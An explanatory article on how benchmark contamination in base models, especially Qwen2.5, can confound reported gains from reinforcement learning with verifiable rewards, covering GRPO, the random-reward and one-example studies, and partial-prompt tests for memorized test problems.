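# Benchmark contamination in base models as a confound in post-training results

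## What is benchmark contamination, and how can it mislead a study of post-training?

Benchmark contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test problems, with or without their answers, in a language model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and a model's score on it is informative only if the model has not seen the problems before. The concern is greatest in research on mathematical reasoning, where many studies train a publicly available model further and report how much its score rises. If the model had already seen the test problems, part of the rise may come from recall, meaning that the model reproduces a stored answer or solution instead of working it out.

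Most of the disputed results concern Qwen2.5, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2024. Suspicion of contamination grew when some of these models improved on mathematics tests even when trained with random rewards.

### Base models, post-training and reward

Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a very large body of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on six open models, four of which share a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Other language models wrote a good part of that corpus. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or write more questions in the same style.

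Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The variant at issue here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a simple program compares the final answer with the reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. As Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, this means researchers don't need to train a separate model to judge the answers. But because the program checks only the final answer, a model that recalls the answer from memory earns the same reward as one that works it out.

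Most of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and instead compares several answers to the same problem.

Take one problem, *q*. The model writes a group of *G* answers, *o*₁ to *o*<sub>G</sub>: 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*, 32 in the training that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*. The checking program gives answer *i* a reward *R*<sub>i</sub>. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

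$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to problems where nearly all the answers are correct or nearly all are wrong. If only one of eight is correct, it gets about +2.65, whereas subtracting the mean alone would give +0.875. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a variant that omits the division for this reason, but this also gives less weight to rare successes on hard problems.

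The last step changes the model's weights so as to raise this objective:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+J_2+\dots+J_G}{G}\right]$$

$$J_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\Big\}$$

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}$$

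Here *J*<sub>i</sub> is the contribution of answer *i*, averaged over its tokens. θ stands for the model's weights, and π<sub>θ</sub> for the probabilities that the model with those weights assigns to tokens. π<sub>old</sub> is the version of the model that generated the answers. *o*<sub>i,t</sub> is the *t*-th token of answer *i*, *o*<sub>i,<t</sub> is everything before it in that answer, and |*o*<sub>i</sub>| is the answer's length in tokens. The ratio *r*<sub>i,t</sub> measures how much more likely the token has become since it was generated. The function "clip" keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than a fifth doesn't increase the objective any further, which keeps single updates small. Clipping also has a side effect on tokens that were already very likely, and some researchers attribute the gains from random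 rewards to it. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, π<sub>ref</sub>, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. 𝔼 denotes the average over problems and sampled answers.

The problems used in post-training are normally separate from the test problems. *DeepSeekMath*'s run, for instance, used about 144,000 questions related to the training material of two benchmarks. A research group can therefore keep test problems out of its own training and still start from a contaminated base model.

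### The benchmarks

GSM8K, released in 2021, contains grade-school math word problems, split into training and test sets. By the time of Qwen2.5, it left little room for improvement. Yang and colleagues report a score of 91.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 7-billion-parameter base model in the Qwen2.5 math series.

MATH, also from 2021, collects problems from mathematics competitions. Most of the argument depends on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH test set. One problem is to find how many whole numbers *n* above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*-th power (the answer is 7).

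The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) are contests for school students. Wu and colleagues use a set of 83 AMC problems. The best AMC scorers go on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each year's AIME has 30 problems and serves as a separate benchmark, such as AIME 2024 or AIME 2025. One more correct answer therefore raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

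MinervaMath dates from 2022 and has 272 questions, mostly in undergraduate science and mathematics. LiveMathBench is newer, and its makers update it. Wu and colleagues use the 100 problems in its May 2025 version.

Yang and colleagues tested their Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, MATH, Minerva Math, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 in the report that accompanied the release, so all of these benchmarks existed by September 2024. AIME 2025 took place the following February, and the LiveMathBench version came later still. The older benchmarks could have leaked into Qwen2.5's training data, but the dates alone don't show that they did.

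### How test problems reach the training data

The most obvious way for test items to enter a model's training data is through web pages that contain them. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search index over 46 terabytes of internet text and searched it for the test items of 24 benchmarks. They split each item into overlapping 50-character strings and classed it as "dirty" if at least 80% of them occurred somewhere in the text. Twelve of the benchmarks showed non-trivial contamination, and a large majority of the contaminated questions appeared together with the correct answer. These results show which test items are on the web, but not which of those pages a given model was trained on, and Alibaba has not published Qwen2.5's training data.

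Test problems also appear in code repositories. Wu and colleagues mention GitHub repositories that contain benchmark problems alongside their official solutions, and Yang and colleagues list code repositories among the sources of their mathematical corpus.

Test problems can also enter training data through synthetic text. A model that has seen a test set may reproduce parts of it when asked to write exercises. *TinyGSM* (2023), which presents a set of 11 million problems written by GPT models, checked for this by searching for overlaps with the GSM8K test set. It found 22 problems that shared a run of 13 words with the test set, and about 38,000 that shared a run of eight. For Qwen2.5-Math, earlier Qwen models wrote part of the pretraining corpus, in some cases by extracting and refining question-and-answer pairs from existing texts. If those texts contained a test problem, the corpus could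 include a reworded version of it.

Developers try to filter out contamination, usually by deleting any training text that shares a long enough run of words, called an n-gram, with a test item. Yang and colleagues looked for runs of 13 after removing irrelevant punctuation and symbols, and also required the longest shared sequence to exceed a ratio of 0.6. They say this second condition helps the filter miss fewer cases, but adding a condition can't make a filter remove more text. Their report says they filtered pretraining data against "datasets such as" GSM8K and MATH. It lists AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and Minerva Math only for post-training data, so it is unclear whether they screened the base model's data for those benchmarks.

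Even a well-run filter of this kind misses rewording. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for training texts that pose the same problem in different words. For CodeForces, a set of programming problems, 75.9% of items had at least one such duplicate among their 100 closest matches, and standard decontamination removed few of the duplicates that the study confirmed. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a report on a training corpus in 36 languages, notes that translation also defeats word matching. A stricter filter can catch more, but it can also remove legitimate training data. When *Skywork-Math* (2024) filtered on matching runs of 10 words instead of 30, it lost about 3% of its synthetic problems, many of them unrelated to the test, and scores on MATH fell by 8 to 12 points depending on the base model. Those numbers can't separate the effect of removing leaked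 problems from the effect of having less practice material.

### What exactly has leaked

Contamination is a bigger problem when the answer leaks along with the question. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) calls a leak of the question alone input contamination and a leak of both input-and-label contamination. A model that has seen only the question may recognize the wording, and may even be able to complete the sentence, but it still has to do the mathematics. It can copy the answer if that was in the data too. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines contamination as a leak of information that gives a signal about the correct response to at least one test item. A question without its answer would hardly count under that definition, though it does in the broader usage.

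Complete leaks occur in current models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model from Baidu, wrote out 80.1% of the GSM8K test set, both questions and answers, with none of those items in its prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 0.8%.

The same paper separately describes "benchmaxxing", in which developers train towards a benchmark without using its test items, for example by generating similar problems or tuning the model to the expected answer format. These scores tend to drop when the tasks change slightly. In the paper's trial on 89 programming tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of versions with altered requirements or starting code. In mathematics, this practice can be hard to distinguish from a true leak. Yang and colleagues found a MATH training problem that asks for the remainder when the sum of 1 to 10 is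 divided by 8. The test set has the same problem with 9 as the divisor. They removed such near-duplicates from their training data, but a study that trains on the standard MATH training set and tests on MATH-500 may well keep them.

### The confound

A confound is a second cause that could produce the same result as the cause being studied. An invented example shows how contamination becomes a confound.

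Suppose a benchmark has 500 math problems, and half of them, with their answers, were in the base model's pretraining data. Before post-training, the model solves 40% of each half. Afterward, it solves 90% of the leaked problems and 42% of the others. The overall score rises from 40% to 66%, and the study reports a gain of 26 points. The unleaked half suggests that the model's mathematical ability improved by about 2 points. Of the net gain of 130 solved problems, 125 came from the leaked half.

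Comparing scores before and after post-training cancels out contamination in the base model only if the leak raises both scores equally. Here the leak had no visible effect before training and a large one afterwards, so subtracting the base model's score leaves the whole effect in the result. The base model scored 40% on both halves, so the leak could not be detected from its scores.

The calculation also requires that the two halves be equally difficult and that someone know which problems leaked, conditions that a real study rarely meets. *Data Contamination* (2022) met both by splitting a test set at random and adding one part, with its answers, to the pretraining text. A model downloaded from the internet comes with no list of leaked problems. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write more generally in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a better benchmark score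 may reflect peculiarities of the training pipeline rather than any improvement in reasoning.

### Stored but not given

The example depends on a model being able to store the answer to a problem and still fail to give it. This can happen because a language model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations, and a memorized solution may be among them without being the most likely. The prompt also affects whether the model gives the answer. Tests often wrap the question in a chat template, the fixed markup used with instruction-tuned models, which a base model may never have encountered in training. Wu and colleagues found that the official template sharply lowered the MATH-500 scores of both Qwen2.5 base models they tested. Post-training teaches the model to handle this markup and to write a full solution with a clearly marked final answer. If a stored solution has that format, it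 can become the most likely continuation even though post-training never included the problem.

*Data Contamination* measures memorization directly after pretraining and exploitation after fine-tuning. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, show the gap between the two. They continued the pretraining of small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 base models on 25 billion tokens and put five copies of the GSM8K test set in the first 2 billion. GSM8K scores jumped, then fell until the contaminated models did about as well as clean copies, so a test at that point would have shown little sign of contamination. After fine-tuning or GRPO on data without any test problems, the contaminated models pulled ahead again, in most cases by 2 to 4 points.

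That is far less than the 50-point jump in the invented example, but five copies is a small number. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark questions with their answers into pretraining data and found that the effect grew with the number of repetitions. The effect faded during later training, but at 144 repetitions it was still statistically significant after a long period of training without the leaked texts. A well-known competition problem that dozens of sites have copied may be closer to the high end of that range.

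## Why did gains from random and wrong rewards raise suspicion?

Between April and June 2025, several research groups trained Qwen2.5 models with less and less supervision and kept reporting gains close to those of ordinary RLVR. These results initially suggested a more efficient way to train, but when one group assigned rewards by coin toss, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points.

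### One label, or none

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the test problems without the answers, a procedure they call test-time reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 answers to each problem, and the most common final answer serves as the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, and GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the 64. If the most common final answer is 12, with 30 of the 64, training pushes the model towards 12 whether or not it is correct.

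With this signal, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

A majority vote carries some information about mathematics. When the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one, the vote selects it, and training makes the model give it more reliably. But the majority answer can also be wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC problems. On some, training recovered solutions that the model's initial majority already had right. On others, training failed to recover correct solutions or made performance worse, which the study attributes to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers.

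Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, kept the reference answer but used only one problem. They filled a training batch with 128 copies of that problem and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on nothing else. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% after training on the larger set.

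One problem that worked well asks how fast the wind must blow to put a given pressure on a sail. The base model was already likely to get most of the solution right and had trouble only at the end, when taking the cube root of 2,048. The root is about 12.7, which 57.8% of the model's sampled answers gave. The dataset's label, 12.8, is slightly wrong.

Wang and colleagues then varied the label. The best MATH-500 score during training was 74.8% with 12.8 as the label, 73.4% with 12.7, and 57.0% with 4, which is plainly wrong. The score also reached 64.4% with 929725, a number the model had almost no chance of producing, even though nearly every answer then gets a reward of 0, which leaves GRPO without a training signal.

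That last gain probably came from an extra term in the training objective that rewards entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly over possible next tokens. Training on the entropy term alone, with no reward for answers, brought the model's score to 63.4%. Wang and colleagues report similar improvements from this term on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta.

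Other groups rewarded low entropy instead. Agarwal and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025), and Prabhudesai and colleagues, in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), trained models to be more confident in the outputs they were already most likely to produce. Zhao and colleagues, in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), rewarded self-certainty, another measure of a model's confidence in its own output. Wu and colleagues write that studies of these methods reported large gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sometimes matching or beating training with labels. Scores on Qwen2.5 models therefore rose whether training made the model more or less certain, and it is hard to see how both signals could be teaching mathematics.

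### The same models and the same tests

Besides a lack of supervision, the studies had models and benchmarks in common. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists ten recent papers on reinforcement learning whose conclusions centred on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including those by Zuo, Prabhudesai and Zhao. Zuo and Wang both tested on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC problems, and of Wang's six benchmarks, only AIME 2025 was newer than Qwen2.5.

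The gains were smaller on AIME 2025, the newer test. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sail problem alone, its score rose by 25.0 points on AMC and 4.1 on AIME 2025. Training on all 1,209 problems added 13.7 points on AIME 2024 and 7.9 on AIME 2025. This is only weak evidence of a leak, because the untrained model also did worse on AIME 2025 (6.7%, against 12.1% on AIME 2024), and a harder exam has fewer problems that the model could learn to solve.

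Both groups also tested other model families. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 5.0 points on MATH-500 from the sail problem, but only 2.4 from the full set of 1,209 problems. Training on majority votes produced considerably larger gains. Zuo and colleagues report that the instruction-tuned Llama3.1-8B rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct from 40.8% to 51.0%. The effect was therefore not confined to Qwen, at least when the training signal carried some information.

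### Coin tosses and wrong answers

Shao and colleagues write in a blog post that the results with one example or no labels led them to ask where the training signal was coming from and how little information a reward needs to contain. To find out, they tested a series of steadily worse rewards. They released their paper in June 2025, revised it in February 2026 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

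The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems with answers. At each of 300 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 problems, and GRPO updated it without the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The runs differed only in how they assigned rewards, except that the run with wrong labels also used a smaller set of problems. Its labels were the base model's majority answers, so it included only the problems on which those answers were wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

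| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A match with the reference answer | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | A match with the most common of 64 answers from the base model | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | A match with a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss, whatever the answer | 15.6 | 21.4 |
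| Format | Any non-empty answer inside the box that the prompt asks for | 22.0 | 13.8 |

The ranking of the rewards depends on when training stops. At step 150 the coin-toss reward was the weakest of the five, but by step 300 it had overtaken the format reward, whose gain had shrunk.

Both versions of the paper report gains of 29.1 points from correct rewards and 21.4 from random rewards. The other figures here come from the first version. The interpretation changed most. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues offered clipping as one hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the revised abstract, they present clipping as the explanation and add that large gains on Qwen models can arise without any genuine improvement in capability.

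Incorrect labels can still provide some useful signal. Shao and colleagues point out that many of them lie close to the true value, so a largely correct solution can still earn the reward, and that the model can match a label only if it writes out a final answer. Random rewards have neither property, which makes them the cleaner test. When the chance of a reward was set at 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1%, the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points on MATH-500. At 0.1%, only about one of the 1,024 answers in each step earned a reward. With no rewards at all, the score didn't change.

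The paper's first version reports AMC gains of 13.8, 24.1 and 21.4 points for format, incorrect and random rewards. These are exactly the same as the MATH-500 gains, so they are probably a copying error. The paper describes the AMC trends as similar, though random rewards added only 4.9 points on AMC for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and took longer to have any effect.

Spurious rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B more on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. On AIME 2024, the model gained 15.3 points with correct rewards, 10.3 with format rewards and 10.2 with either incorrect or random ones. On AIME 2025, correct rewards still did clearly better, and the others ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5. A gain of 10.2 points is about three problems, and Shao and colleagues caution that differences of less than about two points may mean nothing. They speculate that AIME 2025 is further from what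 Qwen learned in pretraining, so spurious rewards had less to bring out.

### The same coin toss on other models

Shao and colleagues trained eight more models with the same five rewards: two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four Llama models, and two OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data.

The general Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 and AMC with every reward, including incorrect labels, except the random one. The two OLMo2 models made significant gains only with correct rewards and stayed roughly flat with spurious ones. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved with informative rewards, but otherwise its score stayed level or fell. The OLMo2 and Llama models also started lower, at 9.0% for OLMo2-7B and 36.8% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, so they may have had less ability for any kind of training to draw out.

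The group also repeated the earlier experiments, with test-time training on majority votes and with the sail problem, on all ten models. Both methods worked consistently on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, did little for the rest. Zuo, however, had reported a 15-point gain for Llama3.1-8B. Some of the disagreement may come from tuning. Shao and colleagues used Zuo's settings without adjusting them for each model, and they left the entropy term out of the one-example runs. Such choices can make a large difference. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500 in their one-example run, while the model that Wang's group had released scored 71.2%. Yiping Wang, the first author of the one-example paper, is also an author of *Spurious Rewards*, so the weaker results did not come from a rival group.

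### Why the pattern pointed to the base model

In the coin-toss run, the model writes 16 answers to a problem. If eight of them win the toss, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so those eight get an advantage of +1 and the other eight get −1. The toss doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so a correct answer is as likely to be pushed down as a wrong one, and over many tosses the average advantage of every answer is zero.

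If most of the answers rewarded at random are correct, most of the penalized ones are too. Shao and colleagues use this to rule out the explanation that random rewards help because most of the rewarded answers are correct.

The coin-flip reward carried no information about which solutions were right, and neither did anything else in the run, since the reference answers weren't used. Whatever allowed the model to solve another hundred or so MATH-500 problems must already have been in its weights. Training could change how often the model used it but could hardly have added it. If the training procedure alone were responsible, it should also have raised the scores of Llama and OLMo2. It mostly didn't, and the obvious difference between the model families is their pretraining data.

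A test without any training supports this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 under its default prompt. When Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text in front of each question, the model scored 68.8%, within two or three points of its score after 300 steps of training with random rewards. Not every randomly chosen text improves the score, but the 19-point gain shows that the default prompt did not bring out everything the model could already do.

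That leaves open what the model had already learned. It could have memorized the answers themselves, and almost any training that changes its usual behavior might make it reproduce them more often. Memorization would fit the large gains on older benchmarks and the small ones on AIME 2025. It would also explain why the effect depends on the model family, since models in a family share much of their pretraining data.

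The gains could also have come from a real skill that the model had used only some of the time. Shao and colleagues favour the habit of writing out Python code as part of a solution, which became more common as the scores rose. If they are right, the model is working the problems out, and the gain should carry over to new problems of the same kind. The poor results on AIME 2025 are only weak evidence against this, because that exam is hard and short.

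Training may also have raised scores by fixing the format of answers. A base model can know how to solve a problem and still be marked wrong because it rambles, repeats itself or never marks a final answer. Wang and colleagues show an untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B responding to a MATH-500 problem by copying out the question and then printing the word "Highlight" over and over. They attribute much of the gain from training on some single examples to fixing such faults, and a similarly large part of the gain from training on the full set. Format can't fully explain the 7B model's results, though. The prompt that produced the highest share of readable answers (93.1%) scored 61.6% on MATH-500, while the mock Latin prompt scored higher with fewer readable answers (84.1%).

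These explanations are compatible. A training run that corrects the model's answer format could also make it produce memorized answers, some of which may contain code. Researchers still disagree about how much each effect contributes. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) treats contamination and clipping as conflicting explanations of the same gains. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) adds the model's general strength as a third explanation and considers the question open, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

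### The replication by Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues repeated the MATH-500 experiment with the same set-up on three models. Random rewards and incorrect majority labels again raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B noticeably, but they had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or lowered its accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained, gained only marginally. Shao's group had also seen marginal gains with that model, even with correct rewards, and conjectured that its earlier reinforcement learning had already produced the available improvement.

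Wu and colleagues added two reference scores to the usual before-and-after comparison. One was the base model's score without the chat template, which had been lowering its results. The other was its pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct, as a rough ceiling on what the model could already do. Compared with these scores, much of the apparent gain disappeared, because training had mostly returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the score the untrained model reached without the template.

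They read this as a sign of recall. The pattern alone doesn't show recall, because a model that had merely learned to cope with the template would follow the same curve whether it was remembering solutions or working them out. The comparison does show that the 49.4% starting point understated the base model's ability, so part of the 21.4-point gain comes from a baseline that was too low.

Wu and colleagues compared two hypotheses to determine whether the gains came from recall or ability. If the benchmark leaked into pretraining, spurious rewards should help only on problems the model has seen. If Qwen2.5 is strong enough at mathematics to benefit from noisy updates, the same rewards should also help on problems written after its release.

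## How can one test whether a base model has memorized a benchmark?

Searching Qwen2.5's training data would be the surest way to learn whether it included MATH-500, but Alibaba has not published that data. Researchers therefore have to rely on the model's output. In one test, they give a base model the beginning of a benchmark problem and check whether it completes the original text. In another, they give it a full problem, let it keep generating text after the answer, and check whether it produces other problems from the same benchmark.

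Both tests assume that if a passage occurred often enough in training, its original wording can become the model's most probable continuation.

### Completing a problem from its opening

Partial-prompt completion means asking a model to complete a test question from its first half. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* points out that earlier studies had used this method. Wu and colleagues used it to audit six mathematics benchmarks in a paper that appeared in July 2025 and then in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

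Wu and colleagues cut each problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and give the opening to the model as plain text, with no chat template or instruction. The model continues by greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token, so the output doesn't depend on random sampling. It can write up to 4,096 tokens, which leaves room for the rest of the problem and a full solution. The researchers then compare the output with the missing part of the problem and check whether the output contains the correct final answer.

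For example, the first 40% of one MATH-500 problem reads "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model, continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", exactly as in the benchmark, and then wrote a solution that ended in the correct answer, 7. The opening words contain no hint of perfect powers or 2²⁴, and many competition problems could begin the same way.

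Llama3.1-8B, a base model of similar size from Meta, received the same opening. It continued with a garbled question about divisors, added five multiple-choice options and picked 16. One would expect roughly this output from a model that has learned the format of competition problems but has not memorized this one.

### Scoring the match

The stricter of the two scores is exact match (EM), the share of problems whose missing part the model reproduces word for word. The other is ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit. It uses the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Let ℓ be the length of that list, *m* the number of words in the missing part of the problem and *n* the number of words in the model's continuation. Then

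$$\text{recall}=\frac{\ell}{m},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\ell}{n},\qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

This is the most common version, but some researchers report recall alone. Wu and colleagues don't specify which they used, and they give the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

In the example above, the missing part is "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power", which has nine words. Suppose a model had written "it the case that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power" instead. Eight of that continuation's ten words match in order, so recall is 8/9, precision is 8/10, and ROUGE-L is 16/19, or about 84. If the model had written "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect cube", seven of the eight words would match, and ROUGE-L would be 14/17, or about 82. Exact match counts both continuations as failures, and ROUGE-L scores them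 almost equally, although only the first states the same problem as the original.

ROUGE-L also has a high floor, because mathematics problems share so much vocabulary. Given 60% of a LiveMathBench problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B all score 32 or 33, although none completes a single problem exactly. On MATH-500, Llama3.1-8B scores 41 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 78, a score that is remarkable only in comparison with that floor.

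Exact match can miss a memorized problem if the model types one formula differently. It flags problems the model hasn't memorized only when so little text is missing that the model can guess it. Many AIME problems, for instance, end by asking for *m* + *n*. Given 80% of the text, Llama3.1-8B completed three of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), an audit of these tests, found that exact match gave no false alarms when the model saw 40–60% of the text, but flagged 8.6% of recent AIME problems at 80%. The 60% results are therefore safer to compare.

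### What the three base models completed

The table gives Wu and colleagues' results when the models received the first 60% of each problem. The first number in each cell is the percentage of problems that the model completed exactly, and the second is the percentage for which its output contained the correct answer.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
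| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 / 53.6 | 21.2 / 30.8 | 3.8 / 2.4 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 / 43.4 | 33.7 / 24.1 | 0.0 / 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 / 13.3 | 13.3 / 6.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 / 2.9 | 0.4 / 2.6 | 0.0 / 1.1 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0.0 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 273 MATH-500 problems word for word, along with 35 AMC problems and six from AIME 2024. It completed none from the two benchmarks released after it. These newer benchmarks are small, so the true completion rates could be above zero. No completions out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and none out of 100 with a rate of up to about 3%. Both limits are far below the rates for MATH-500 and AMC.

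Given the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 65.8% of the problems exactly and Llama3.1-8B completed 17.8%. Given only the first 40%, Qwen still completed 39.2%, while Llama completed 0.6% (three problems). This pattern is expected if most of Llama's completions were guessable endings and many of Qwen's came from memory.

Mathematical skill might make a model somewhat better at guessing how a problem continues where the mathematics limits the possibilities, but competition problems are full of arbitrary numbers that skill would not reveal. One AIME 2024 problem begins by asking for the largest possible real part of (75 + 117*i*). Qwen2.5-7B continued with *z* + (96 + 144*i*)/*z*, where *z* is a complex number with |*z*| = 4. This continuation matches the exam, and neither 96 nor 144 follows from the opening. If skill explained such completions, the model should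 also have completed some problems from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which are similar in style.

A benchmark can evidently be public for years without showing signs of memorization on this test. MinervaMath has been available since 2022, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of its 272 problems, and the model's ROUGE-L score of 31 is no higher than on LiveMathBench. Perhaps fewer websites copied MinervaMath's undergraduate science questions than well-known competition problems, though nobody has shown this for Qwen's training data.

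Qwen2.5-Math-7B started from a general Qwen2.5 model and was further pretrained on mathematical text. It completed well over twice as many MATH-500 problems as Qwen2.5-7B, but only a few more AMC problems. Most likely, the general model had already memorized many of the AMC problems, and the mathematical text included more copies of MATH-500 or made it easier for the model to recall problems it had already memorized.

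These results are hard to reconcile with the developers' account. Yang and colleagues say that they filtered the pretraining data against MATH. Their filter could have missed paraphrases, but a paraphrase could not have taught the model the exact wording. If the completions come from memory, some nearly verbatim copies must have passed the filter.

Test problems could have passed the filter in at least two ways. The developers may have filtered only the mathematical corpus and not the data behind the general model, which on its own completes a fifth of MATH-500. The filter also kept any text whose longest shared sequence fell below a set ratio, so a test problem in the middle of a long page might have passed, depending on how the developers calculated that ratio. It is unclear whether they filtered the pretraining data for AMC and AIME 2024 at all.

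### From the question to the answer

The second number in each table cell is the partial-prompt answer accuracy. A model that correctly answers a problem after seeing only part of it has probably drawn on something outside the prompt. But a model can also get the answer right in other ways, so this score needs more careful interpretation than exact match.

Llama3.1-8B's score of 2.4% on partial problems is a poor reference point, because this base model answered only 1.6% of MATH-500 correctly in the same set-up even when given the full problems. Its low score on partial problems therefore shows little about memorization. The post-trained version, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, is a better comparison. It scored 43.6% with the full text, 15.0% with the first 60% of each problem and 7.4% with the first 40%.

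Some of the 15.0% must come from problems whose opening contains everything needed to solve them, and some from lucky guesses, because the check covers only the final value, which is often a small whole number. Wu and colleagues found one such case on AIME 2025, where Llama3.1-8B reached a correct answer by faulty reasoning.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 53.6% is well above that level. When the problems were cut short, the model kept about three-quarters of its full-text score of 72.2%, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct kept about a third of its own.

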